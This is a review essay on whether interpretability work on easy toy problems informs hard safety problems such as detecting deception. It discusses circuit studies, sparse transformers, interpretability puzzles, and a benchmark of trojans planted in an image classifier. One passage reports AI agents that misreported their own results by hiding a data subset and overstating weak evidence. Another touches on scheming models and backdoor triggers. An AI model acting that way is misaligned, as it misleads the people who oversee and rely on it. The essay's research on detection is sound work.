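*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to early brain imaging. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The scanner took measurements at so many points that some matched the photographs by chance, and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

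Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result in AI by giving 300 film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. The network had learned nothing, yet several components of its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive or negative. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment more accurately than one would expect from an untrained network. This is probably because a random network still passes on some information about the input words, and a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in bad reviews. If so, the probe found information present in the network rather than a computation the network performs.

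Circuit studies rely more on interventions than on correlations, which makes this error less likely. However, Méloux and colleagues cite work on small models in which researchers found several incompatible explanations that all passed the usual causal tests, and found some even in random networks. They conclude that interpretability has a deeper problem than the salmon study had. A statistical correction was enough to fix the salmon study's error, but no correction can choose between explanations that fit the data equally well.

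*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much an analyst's choices matter for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk systems work. Such documents are of little use if two competent analysts would describe the same system differently. Mahale varied seven kinds of choice, such as the ablation method, the evaluation metric and the wording of the prompts, using only options from published implementations. A preregistered plan combined these options into 18,480 analyses. One of the seven search procedures crashed every time, which left 15,840. In more than half of these, no circuit met the required threshold, so only 7,561 produced a result.

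A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour takes place and how many components are involved. Mahale's main measure is the chance that two analyses drawn at random give different statements. If a share *p* of the analyses gives statement *c*, this chance is approximately

*F* = 1 − Σ *p*(*c*)²

*F* was 73.2%, out of a maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. The most common statement, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is located in many components in the early layers. The next most common, reached in 28.5%, was that it is located in a few components in the late layers. A researcher could have found a published method to support either account.

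The headline figure of 73.2% overstates the disagreement about mechanisms. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the methods did pick up something real. Standardising the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, lowered the original 73.2% only to 59.4%.

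The study is also limited to one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. The grid gives every published option equal weight, while an experienced analyst would reject some combinations. The results come from automated searches, whereas the original team built its circuit by hand and drew on many further experiments. Even so, 27% is a lot of disagreement about something as basic as which part of the model performs the task.

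Mahale varied choices that analysts could defend openly. Some choices appear only in a paper's code, so readers may not know about them. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code and checks whether the two agree. They tested it on 30 projects, only ten of which were by human researchers and the rest by AI agents.

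Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that did not match the results. In one project, an AI agent reported a score for how well a circuit predicted acronyms but did not mention that its code had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset the score rose from 0.66 to 0.72, so using the subset had made the result look slightly worse. In another project, an agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that kept −4.2% of the original performance, meaning the circuit slightly favoured the wrong answer.

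These rates do not mean that 90% of published findings are false. Two thirds of the projects were not done by human researchers, and a project failed if any one of three automated runs found a fault on any item of a long checklist. Those faults included software that no longer installed properly. The human projects had problems too. One lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in its paper, and another included a notebook that would not open.

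Bai and colleagues also had human experts review the same projects. The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and 51 that they had missed. These counts are rough because each project had only one human reviewer, and the reviewers were among the study's authors. The agent's agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to around 45% when it could read only the final report, which is normally all that readers of a published paper can see.

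### What a paper can disclose

Most of these problems are fairly easy to fix. The easiest fix is for researchers to explain in the paper itself, not only in a companion post, how they chose the task. A sentence or two would be enough to say whether they picked a behaviour because it mattered, looked easy, or was the first thing they tried.

Researchers can also report how many behaviours, prompts and methods they tried. Anthropic's figure of "about a quarter" is a start, but a count with a stated standard for success would be better. "We tried 80 prompts, and in 20 of them our intervention changed the answer as predicted" would let another team check the rate. For the choice of method, Mahale proposes listing every setting a competent analyst could defend, running them all, and reporting the share of runs that support the most common conclusion. The loosest standard in the study would require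 80% agreement, and the claim about GPT-2 got 41%. Running thousands of analyses is feasible for a small model and an automated method, but a dozen well-chosen alternatives may be more realistic for a large model.

The most informative addition would be a random sample beside the best examples. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* went further in 2017 by showing every unit in the layers it covered. A language model has too many behaviours to show them all, but even a small sample would help. In the invented example above, a team that drew 50 behaviours at random would expect to explain about five. If the true success rate were 60%, it would expect to explain about 30, so 50 attempts would be enough to tell the two rates apart. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. At that speed, 50 attempts would take one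 person between 50 and 100 hours, not counting validation.

Each explanation in a sample needs checks that it would fail if it were false. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, and Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on a network with random weights, a test they call a very low bar. Researchers also have to decide what to sample from. Ordinary text is full of predictable tokens that nobody needs explained, so Anthropic's team filtered them out. It also contains hardly any examples of the behaviour that worries safety researchers. If one prompt in 10,000 led a model to deceive its user, a random sample of 50 would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. To learn how well its method handles deception, a team would have to collect cases of deception first and then sample from those.

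## Can success on an easy problem tell us anything about a hard one?

Researchers who explain an easy behaviour usually hope to learn something about hard ones, such as deception. They learn more from failure on the easy case than from success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method has a 50% chance of working on deception. If it works on deception, it has a 95% chance of working on an easy task as well, and if it doesn't, it still has a 60% chance. Success on the easy task would raise the chance that the method works on deception from 50% to about 61%, while failure would lower it to about 11%.

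The disagreement is largely about the 60% figure. If toy tasks are so easy that nearly any method works on them, the figure should be close to 95%, and success on a toy task is almost no evidence that a method will work on a hard problem. Casper argued for something like this in 2023.

### Why toy problems might differ in kind

In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), Casper divided circuit research into two steps. Researchers come up with a hypothesis about what a network is doing, and then they test it. Casper thought testing might not be very difficult, thanks to methods like causal scrubbing, but that coming up with hypotheses was hard. Together with a follow-up post, the argument goes roughly like this:

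1. In the published studies, a person could easily write a program for the task, so it was easy to guess the mechanism.
2. People use neural networks for problems where nobody can write the program.
3. Dangerous failures in advanced systems will therefore come from mechanisms that nobody can guess beforehand.
4. Producing hypotheses about such mechanisms is the hard part of the work, and toy tasks let researchers skip it.

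Casper compared producing hypotheses to program synthesis, the field that tries to make computers write programs from a specification or examples. Writing a few toy programs by hand does little to advance that field, and Casper expected toy interpretability problems to be no more useful for solving real ones.

However, knowing a program for a task doesn't always reveal the network's mechanism. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Anyone can program this in one line. The network did something much stranger. It represented each number as an angle, as if on a clock face with 113 hours, and combined the angles with a rule from trigonometry:

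cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers, and *w* is 2π*k*/113 for a few whole numbers *k*. The network then gave its highest score to the answer *c* with the largest sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over those values of *w*. The researchers got this hypothesis from periodic patterns inside the network, so they did not skip the hard step. But they knew exactly what function the network computed, and nobody would know that about a hidden goal.

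Casper's point about why people use neural networks is convincing for whole systems, but the parts of such a system may not all be equally hard to describe. Nobody could write GPT-2 by hand, yet some of its attention heads continue repeated sequences, a task that a few lines of code can do.

A dangerous failure might also have a simple mechanism. In the same post, Casper wrote that detecting deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans. A trojan can follow a rule as short as "if this phrase appears, approve the payment". Developers would understand this rule at once if they saw it, but the phrase is hard to find. One commenter thought deception was much fuzzier, because it depends on standards for how a model reasons and may not produce behaviour that looks very different. If the commenter is right, deception fits Casper's argument better than the comparison with trojans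 suggests.

The comparison with program synthesis depends on whether researchers can divide the problem into parts. A programming language with 20 instructions has 3.2 million possible programs of five instructions and about 10²⁶ of twenty. Finding the right short program by trying them all teaches a researcher almost nothing about how to find the long one. But if the long program consists of four blocks of five instructions, and a researcher can check each block separately, the search takes at most 12.8 million attempts. Unlike a program synthesiser that sees only inputs and outputs, a researcher with access to a network's weights can at least try to check parts separately, by intervening on one at a time.

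Casper anticipated part of this reply. Casper compared using a network's structure to write down a program to translating between programming languages, which was also hard to automate in 2023 and which language models had done with limited success. This evidence is out of date because language models now translate large programs. They can also propose hypotheses about networks, the kind of automation Casper thought mechanistic interpretability needed. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short Python functions describing when a single weight matters. Neural networks remain harder to translate than Python because they aren't divided into readable pieces.

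### The exchange under Casper's post

Another commenter thought Casper had overstated the case, because it was possible, but far from obvious, that mechanistic interpretability required program synthesis. They added that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict, and that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that helped with real ones.

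Casper accepted the point about the history of science but doubted that it applied here, for two reasons. The first was that the comparison with program synthesis suggested toy problems were fundamentally more tractable than real ones. The second was that toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and Casper saw no clear trend towards this after six years of circuits research. Casper found unpredictable benefits plausible but "a little hand-wavy", and doubted that they would help safety in particular.

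The first reason mostly restates the original argument, so it is only as strong as the comparison. The second reason does not depend on the comparison. Even if easy and hard problems are alike in principle, a long period without useful tools is a reason to doubt that researchers are progressing from the easy ones to the hard ones. How much doubt is justified depends on how long that progress should take, which neither side estimated.

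Casper still wanted some basic science alongside the engineering, but said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that engineering would be especially important if very powerful AI arrived soon.

### Do complex systems come apart?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a more general objection in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components influence each other through many weak connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems by starting with the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

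Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model is too large for a paragraph to explain. Its weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

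This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker against an explanation that covers only one behaviour or is as long as a biology textbook. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger point about edge cases. A short explanation keeps the main patterns but loses the exceptions, which are often where the risks are. The GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects has this problem on a small scale, since it matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

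An earlier essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, suggests that there may be no shortcut for predicting a complex agent's behavior, and that the most efficient method is generally to run the agent in the exact environment of interest. If so, practice on easy cases wouldn't help researchers find a shortcut for hard ones.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to arguments of this kind, though it was written to answer a different critic, Charbel-Raphaël, whose *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputes most of the proposed ways for interpretability to reduce risk. The reply grants that a complete understanding of AI down to the neuron is neither likely nor desirable, but argues that real systems tend to have separate scales. For example, an engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand by treating it as rods and joints, because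 the arrangement of atoms in the steel affects the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities, such as strain and heat.

Networks might be similar. Simple circuits could sit at the bottom, grammar and chess positions above them, and parts of logical reasoning higher still. Deception would be a high-level behaviour. If only a couple of behaviours at that level are active for any one token, a monitor could check each token for deception with fairly little compute. The author calls this a "plausible myth" and doesn't think it's more than 50% likely. The idea only has to be possible, because the author's aim is to refute the claim that interpretability has almost no chance of working.

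The argument that the scales are separate helps the defenders of easy case studies less than one might expect. If it is right, a bridge engineer has little need to study atoms, and someone looking for deception may have little need to know how a model completes a repeated sequence. Hendrycks and Hiscott reach a similar conclusion. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. They also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that studying single components reveals rather little.

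So the small circuits may be useful mainly as practice, for developing methods and concepts that researchers can then use at a higher level. The reply also takes seriously the possibility that today's ways of finding features and circuits are irrelevant to understanding deception.

### What easy problems are good for

Practice is more useful when each attempt takes little time. A researcher can train a tiny model, inspect every part of it, change one thing and train it again in less time than it takes to set up one experiment on a large model. In late 2022 Neel Nanda argued for studying toy language models, which have only a few layers but learn from real text. One of his main examples was induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Anthropic researchers first explained these heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, and the heads later turned up in much larger models.

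A toy model can also isolate one difficulty. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. This is hard to study in a large model because nobody has a list of its concepts. In 2022 Anthropic researchers built tiny networks whose concepts they chose themselves. One network had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When each concept appeared rarely enough, the network arranged them like the corners of a regular pentagon.

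Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is active, a simple readout of either neighbour wrongly shows cos 72°, or about 31% of full strength. If every concept is active 1% of the time, at least one of the other four is active alongside it only about 4% of the time. The errors are then rare enough for the extra storage to outweigh them. The experiment shows why a network might mix concepts together and under what conditions, but it can't show what a large model stores. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed concepts.

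Another advantage of easy problems is that they can have known answers, which makes failure informative. For example, a tool called Tracr turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. If an interpretability method can't recover that program, researchers have found a fault in the method without needing a theory of deception. The weakness of this test is that a human-written program may be tidier than anything a network learns.

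### Why fruit flies worked

Geneticists faced a similar choice in the early twentieth century. Human heredity was hard to study because generations are long, families are small and researchers could not arrange matings. Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory at Columbia University bred fruit flies instead. Fruit flies have only four pairs of chromosomes, produce a new generation in about two weeks, and can have hundreds of offspring per pair. In 1910 Morgan found a male with white eyes and showed that the trait was inherited together with the X chromosome.

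Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant then worked out how to map genes. Paired chromosomes swap pieces when an animal makes eggs or sperm, and a swap is more likely to separate two genes that lie far apart. Sturtevant estimated the distance between two genes by counting how often offspring inherited one trait without the other. In 1983 researchers used the same logic to place the gene for Huntington's disease on human chromosome 4.

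Research on flies taught biologists about humans because both species inherited the same basic machinery from a common ancestor. Biologists could also check each finding in other species, and some findings did not hold. A fly with two X chromosomes and a Y is female, since flies determine sex by the number of X chromosomes. Many biologists assumed that humans did the same, and further work on flies could not have revealed the error. They learned otherwise in 1959, when researchers examined patients' chromosomes and found that people with two X chromosomes and a Y are male.

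Small and large transformers also share a basic design and a training method, and often learn from similar text. That is some reason to expect similar mechanisms, though a weaker one than common descent. A large model might learn a completely different solution because it has more capacity, so researchers have to check whether the same mechanism appears there. If powerful AI arrives soon, they will also have less time than geneticists, who took more than seventy years to get from Morgan's white-eyed fly to the Huntington's result.

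### Transformers built to be readable

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, makes the most detailed recent case for starting with easy problems. Gao argues for trying to understand networks completely, even if less ambitious methods are more useful today. Gao reasons that a model that is scheming may look the same from outside as one that isn't, and that developers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

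Gao's evidence comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Most circuit studies try to untangle an ordinary model, but this team trained new models that were less tangled from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron could connect to only a few others.

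The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a fixed level of accuracy when they ablated everything else by setting it to its average value over the training text. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

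The quotation mark circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, is simple enough to describe in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another identifies whether it is single or double. Later in the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over a hundred, so the team predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Defenders of easy cases need more results like this, where studying an easy case in an unusual kind of model reveals a weakness in ordinary ones.

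Gao compares this progress with the GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects. That circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. Gao says the new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and pass a slightly stricter test.

The comparison favors the new method, as Gao partly acknowledges, because the older team had to explain an existing model, while the newer team could train a model to be simple. Other researchers have trained tiny transformers that identify indirect objects with two attention heads, but this didn't make GPT-2's own circuit any smaller. Gao and colleagues also chose the three circuits they examined by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day.

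### How much of the sparse model is readable?

Gao admits that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the chosen circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured something close to this. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. For each weight, a language model proposed up to 100 short descriptions of when it matters, for example "after a verb of speaking". The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied, and calculated

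recovery = 1 − (*L*(description) − *L*(normal)) / (*L*(removed) − *L*(normal))

where *L* is the model's average prediction error. If removing the weight completely raises the error by 0.010, and restoring it only where the description applies leaves a rise of 0.002, the recovery is 80%. A description that covers almost everything would pass this test without being informative. They therefore rejected any that applied to more than half the text, and required that restoring the weight everywhere else recover no more than 25%. The description itself had to recover at least 75%, and it had to do so reliably on new text.

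| Model | Sampled nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, although the test is harder for ordinary models to pass because few of their weights have a large effect on their own. Even in the best model, about 85% of the sampled weights had no reliable short description. And a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes.

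The chosen circuits may also not reflect how the model works. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then gave the search procedure a nonsense task, in which the model should say "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had presumably never learned the task. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

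In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman. A circuit can solve all of these by reading the first name, or by reading the second and choosing the opposite gender. Only the first strategy works when both names have the same gender. The model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, but many of the circuits were wrong on nearly all of them. Those circuits, though small and readable, didn't describe what the model was doing.

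Drori blames the search procedure and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The criticism may not apply in full to the original circuits, because Drori set the removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori could find these faults because the tasks were so simple that the two possible strategies were obvious. On a task that nobody understood, researchers might have mistaken the same misleading circuits for a discovery.

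### From half a dozen neurons to a frontier model

Gao and colleagues don't expect to build frontier models this way. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team has had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. When Gao announced the paper on the Alignment Forum (leogao, 2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. A model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

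Gao proposes working up to harder problems step by step. Better measures of interpretability could lead to an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018. Studying it would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2, and they might find patterns that recur in models of every size. Gao and colleagues hope to get as far as GPT-3 and then look for the same patterns in frontier models.

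The team also proposes explaining only a small part of an existing model. They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on ending a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect. The team suggests using this method on deception or refusal. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also work on ordinary models, but want to avoid training a separate sparse one.

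One commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable, because AI systems absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold. To be certain of the answer to even one question, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that made the answer wrong. Complications like the backup and negative heads in the GPT-2 study of indirect objects had also made the commenter less hopeful about good approximate answers. The commenter had therefore learned something about the difficulty of harder tasks from one chosen for being easy, and still wanted this research to continue as part of a wider mix.

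### What would show that the path is blocked?

Not everyone agrees that such research needs a planned route to safety. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue that included Nanda and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one participant asked whether it might be enough for research to seem promising and get some feedback from reality. That may be enough for a single project, but it is too permissive as a defence of a whole field's preference for easy problems, because every easy success would count as progress whatever happened afterwards. Casper reasonably proposed that researchers doing exploratory work should always be able to explain how it could plausibly lead to practical methods. If the explanation depends on a step that nobody is working on, perhaps someone should work on it.

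Gao has described such a route, and researchers could detect some of the ways it might fail. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a search procedure that finds faithful circuits. If the sparse models' circuits were then no smaller than ordinary models' circuits, the first step would lose its main evidence. The share of weights with a reliable description could also fall as sparse models became more capable. Or the bridges could work for quotation marks but not for refusal, which would suggest that the method depends on the task being simple. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and that this would limit the whole approach.

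It is less clear how bad the results would have to be to count against the plan. Gao says the strictest available measures give every current technique a score of exactly zero, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the post sets no target score or deadline. A team that built an interpretable GPT-1 could make its own prediction before starting on GPT-2, for instance that at least half of the circuits it had found would reappear in the larger model. If only a tenth did, the team would have little reason to expect work on GPT-2 to prepare it for GPT-3.

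## What happens when the problem is not picked for being easy?

In February 2023, Casper trained two small networks on secret rules, published them with a few hints, and challenged readers to recover each rule and explain how the network applied it. Casper argued that a solution would be one of the first clear cases of mechanistic interpretability solving a problem that nobody had picked for being solvable that way. Casper also thought that an approach that failed at this level was unlikely to do much for AI safety.

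Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first puzzle and, with a reservation, the second. Each puzzle took them about 24 working hours, and Heimersheim spent a few more days on further tests and the write-up. Several other people got stuck, and Casper had expected the puzzles to stay unsolved for longer.

### A secret rule about handwritten digits

The first network was a small image classifier. Its inputs came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and its output was 0 or 1. Casper's rule used one particular image, a handwritten "1". To label a new image *x*, Casper measured its distance from this reference image *c* by adding up the differences between corresponding pixels:

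*d* = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Images very close to or very far from the reference image got the label 1, and those in between got 0. The trained network labeled 95.58% of the test images correctly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with a layer of 200 neurons just before the output. When they plotted the layer's activity along its two main directions of variation, the images formed a V, with images labeled 0 at the corner and images labeled 1 along the two arms. They then generated a picture of what each neuron responded to. The neurons that produced one arm (detectors) responded most strongly to a shape like a "1", and those that produced the other (anti-detectors) to its negative, with light and dark reversed. The researchers counted 48 detectors, 31 anti-detectors and 121 neurons that did nothing. The network outputs 1 if either group responds strongly enough, and 0 otherwise.

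Their version of the rule multiplies pixels where Casper's subtracts them, giving each image the score Σ *x*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − ½). The two are nearly equivalent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every pixel of the reference image is fully black or fully white, then

*d* = Σ *c*ᵢ − 2 Σ *x*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − ½)

so a middling distance always means a middling score. The reference image has a few grey pixels, which makes the match slightly inexact.

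The explanation did well in tests. Their rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. For images that resembled the negative, switching off the anti-detectors reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while switching off the detectors made almost no difference. The reverse was true for images that resembled the "1". In a causal scrubbing test, the network kept 93–94% of its labels. It would have kept about half if the explanation were entirely wrong.

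Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, and it counts against the strongest form of the streetlight critique, that these methods work only on problems their users have picked. But the puzzle was easier than it looks, because Casper had told readers that the rule would fit in one sentence and had given them the reference image as a hint. One person found the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. Casper regretted the hint but was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have managed without it. That seems plausible, since they had noticed the "1" shapes in the neurons before they tried the reference image.

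### A rule the network never learned

The second network was a transformer with one layer. It took two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it was right on 97.27% of the rest. Casper had made the rule deliberately awkward:

1. Start with *z* = 0.
2. Add 3 if *x*² < 200√*y*.
3. Subtract 2 if *y*² < 600√*x*.
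4. Round *x*^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to *z*.
5. Add 5.5 if *y* < 133 − *x* and *z* < −3.
6. Answer 0 if *z* is negative, and 1 otherwise.

For *x* = 30, this gives 0 for every *y* up to 20 and 1 from 21 onwards. On a grid of all the pairs, the answers form irregular stripes with some curved edges.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had more or less memorised the picture. It learned two scores for every value of *x* and two for every value of *y*. It adds the first score for *x* to the first score for *y*, does the same with the second scores, and answers 1 if both totals are high enough. The attention heads seemed to matter little, because 92.9% of the answers stayed the same when the researchers fixed the attention pattern at its average. Causal scrubbing preserved about 94% of the answers.

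They did not recover the six steps and argued that nobody could, because the network did not contain them. It had learned values for its training pairs and interpolated between them. Casper accepted this and declared the puzzle solved, "just with an asterisk".

Casper thought the result showed how cherry-picked tasks can do harm by giving the impression that neural networks run neat programs. The best-known study of modular addition had found such a program in a very similar network. If most networks interpolate instead, researchers are looking for programs that aren't there. Casper also thought the result weakened the hope that people could learn about the world by studying what a model has learned, because an excellent account of this model did not reveal the rule behind its data.

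Casper nevertheless agreed with the solvers that failing to recover the rule was not a loss for the field in general. They had already said in their write-up that they could explain most of what the network did, which was what they cared about. This is mostly the right priority for safety, because an auditor wants to know what a model will do, regardless of what produced its training data. The solvers also doubted that knowing the rule would help anyone predict the network, but they were probably wrong. Casper's rule agrees with the network on 98.6% of all pairs, while the scores they extracted reproduce about 91.5% of its answers. The rule can't predict the network's mistakes, however, and Casper also complained that nobody had explained why those mistakes cluster along the curved edges.

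A second analyst disagreed about the mechanism. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a post from later in 2023, proposes that the network does have a coherent algorithm. On this account, each value of *x* is a row of the picture, which the network fills in using a few simple operations, such as "make the right-hand part 1" or "make the left-hand part 0". The author deliberately picked four of the 1,024 neurons, and these matched the network's answers on 98.7% of pairs. The author also found that attention is useful. Fixing every head at its average preserved 92.9% of the answers, as before, but leaving just two of the eight heads free raised this to 98.9%.

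The author wasn't certain of this account, and had an advantage over the first team because Casper's rule was public by then. But if the new account is right and the old one is wrong, causal scrubbing approved a wrong explanation despite being a very strict test. Casper found the new case compelling and thought it notable that the two projects had produced such different pictures of one process. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the author later suggested that the network could use row patterns and still find the edges by interpolation. Either way, two careful attempts to explain a one-layer network did not end in agreement, even though the researchers could check their accounts on every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model.

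Casper described both puzzles as "completely toy". Others have continued to set such problems for strangers. In its monthly 2026 series *Mech Interp Puzzles*, Bau Lab asks readers to work out how small networks perform tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence.

### Planted flaws in an image classifier

Casper wanted later tests to be less artificial. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues implanted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They did this by altering at most about 1 in 1,500 training images for each trojan and training the network a little further. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image a bullfrog. Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans.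 The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label the photograph a cicada about 31% of the time.

Trojans are useful for this purpose because they are hard to find with ordinary test images, and the people who planted them know the right answer. The team drew the affected categories at random rather than choosing them to suit any method, but it chose triggers that members of the public would recognise.

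The team compared nine methods that start from a category, such as "cicada", and generate or search for images that push the network towards it. For each trojan, people saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from a list of eight. One hundred people judged each method, and another hundred saw the images from all nine together. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger guessed at random, only about 42% recognised it, since 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.125 ≈ 0.49. None of the methods helped people find the style triggers.

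Most of these methods produce images without explaining the computation that links the trigger to the mistake, so the benchmark tests interpretability in a broad sense. In a comparison more relevant to mechanistic work, Casper and colleagues visualised the ten internal neurons that most increased the network's score for the target category. This helped people less than visualising the output for that category, probably because the network recognises a trigger through patterns across many neurons and the chosen neurons also respond to irrelevant things.

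The team cautioned that a useful tool might score badly, because multiple-choice questions about 12 trojans are a narrow test. But natural flaws may be harder to find than trojans, which training tends to make unusually strong associations. People taking the test also knew which category to investigate and had the right answer among their choices, advantages that nobody auditing a real model would have.

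A public competition followed, from September 2023 to March 2024. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team beat the 49% record with an improved version of an earlier method, training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. Entrants could also look for four more secret triggers, with no list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

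This result is better than the multiple-choice scores might suggest, since entrants had to name an object out of everything a photograph can show. However, both entries that found all four compared the compromised network with an ordinary one. One of these, by Angus Nicolson, measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of named concepts, then kept the concepts that affected only the compromised one. An auditor who suspects a flaw in a new model may have no clean copy to compare it with. Entrants also knew which categories the triggers led to. The style triggers remained unidentified, and Casper and colleagues could not tell whether the methods were too weak or people can't recognise such triggers from pictures.

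### How a language model remembers facts

The 2025 review of open problems cites "Fact Finding", a late-2023 series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team about a real language model, as a less successful attempt to go beyond the easy cases. The team chose its own problem, but partly because it expected the problem to be hard. Most circuit studies had relied on behaviours that involved only a few important components, and this team wanted one that a model would spread across many neurons.

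"Fact Finding" studied how Pythia 2.8B, a mid-sized open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model should answer "basketball". The team collected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model could name correctly. Plenty of people called Michael or Jordan don't play basketball, so the model must combine the first and last names.

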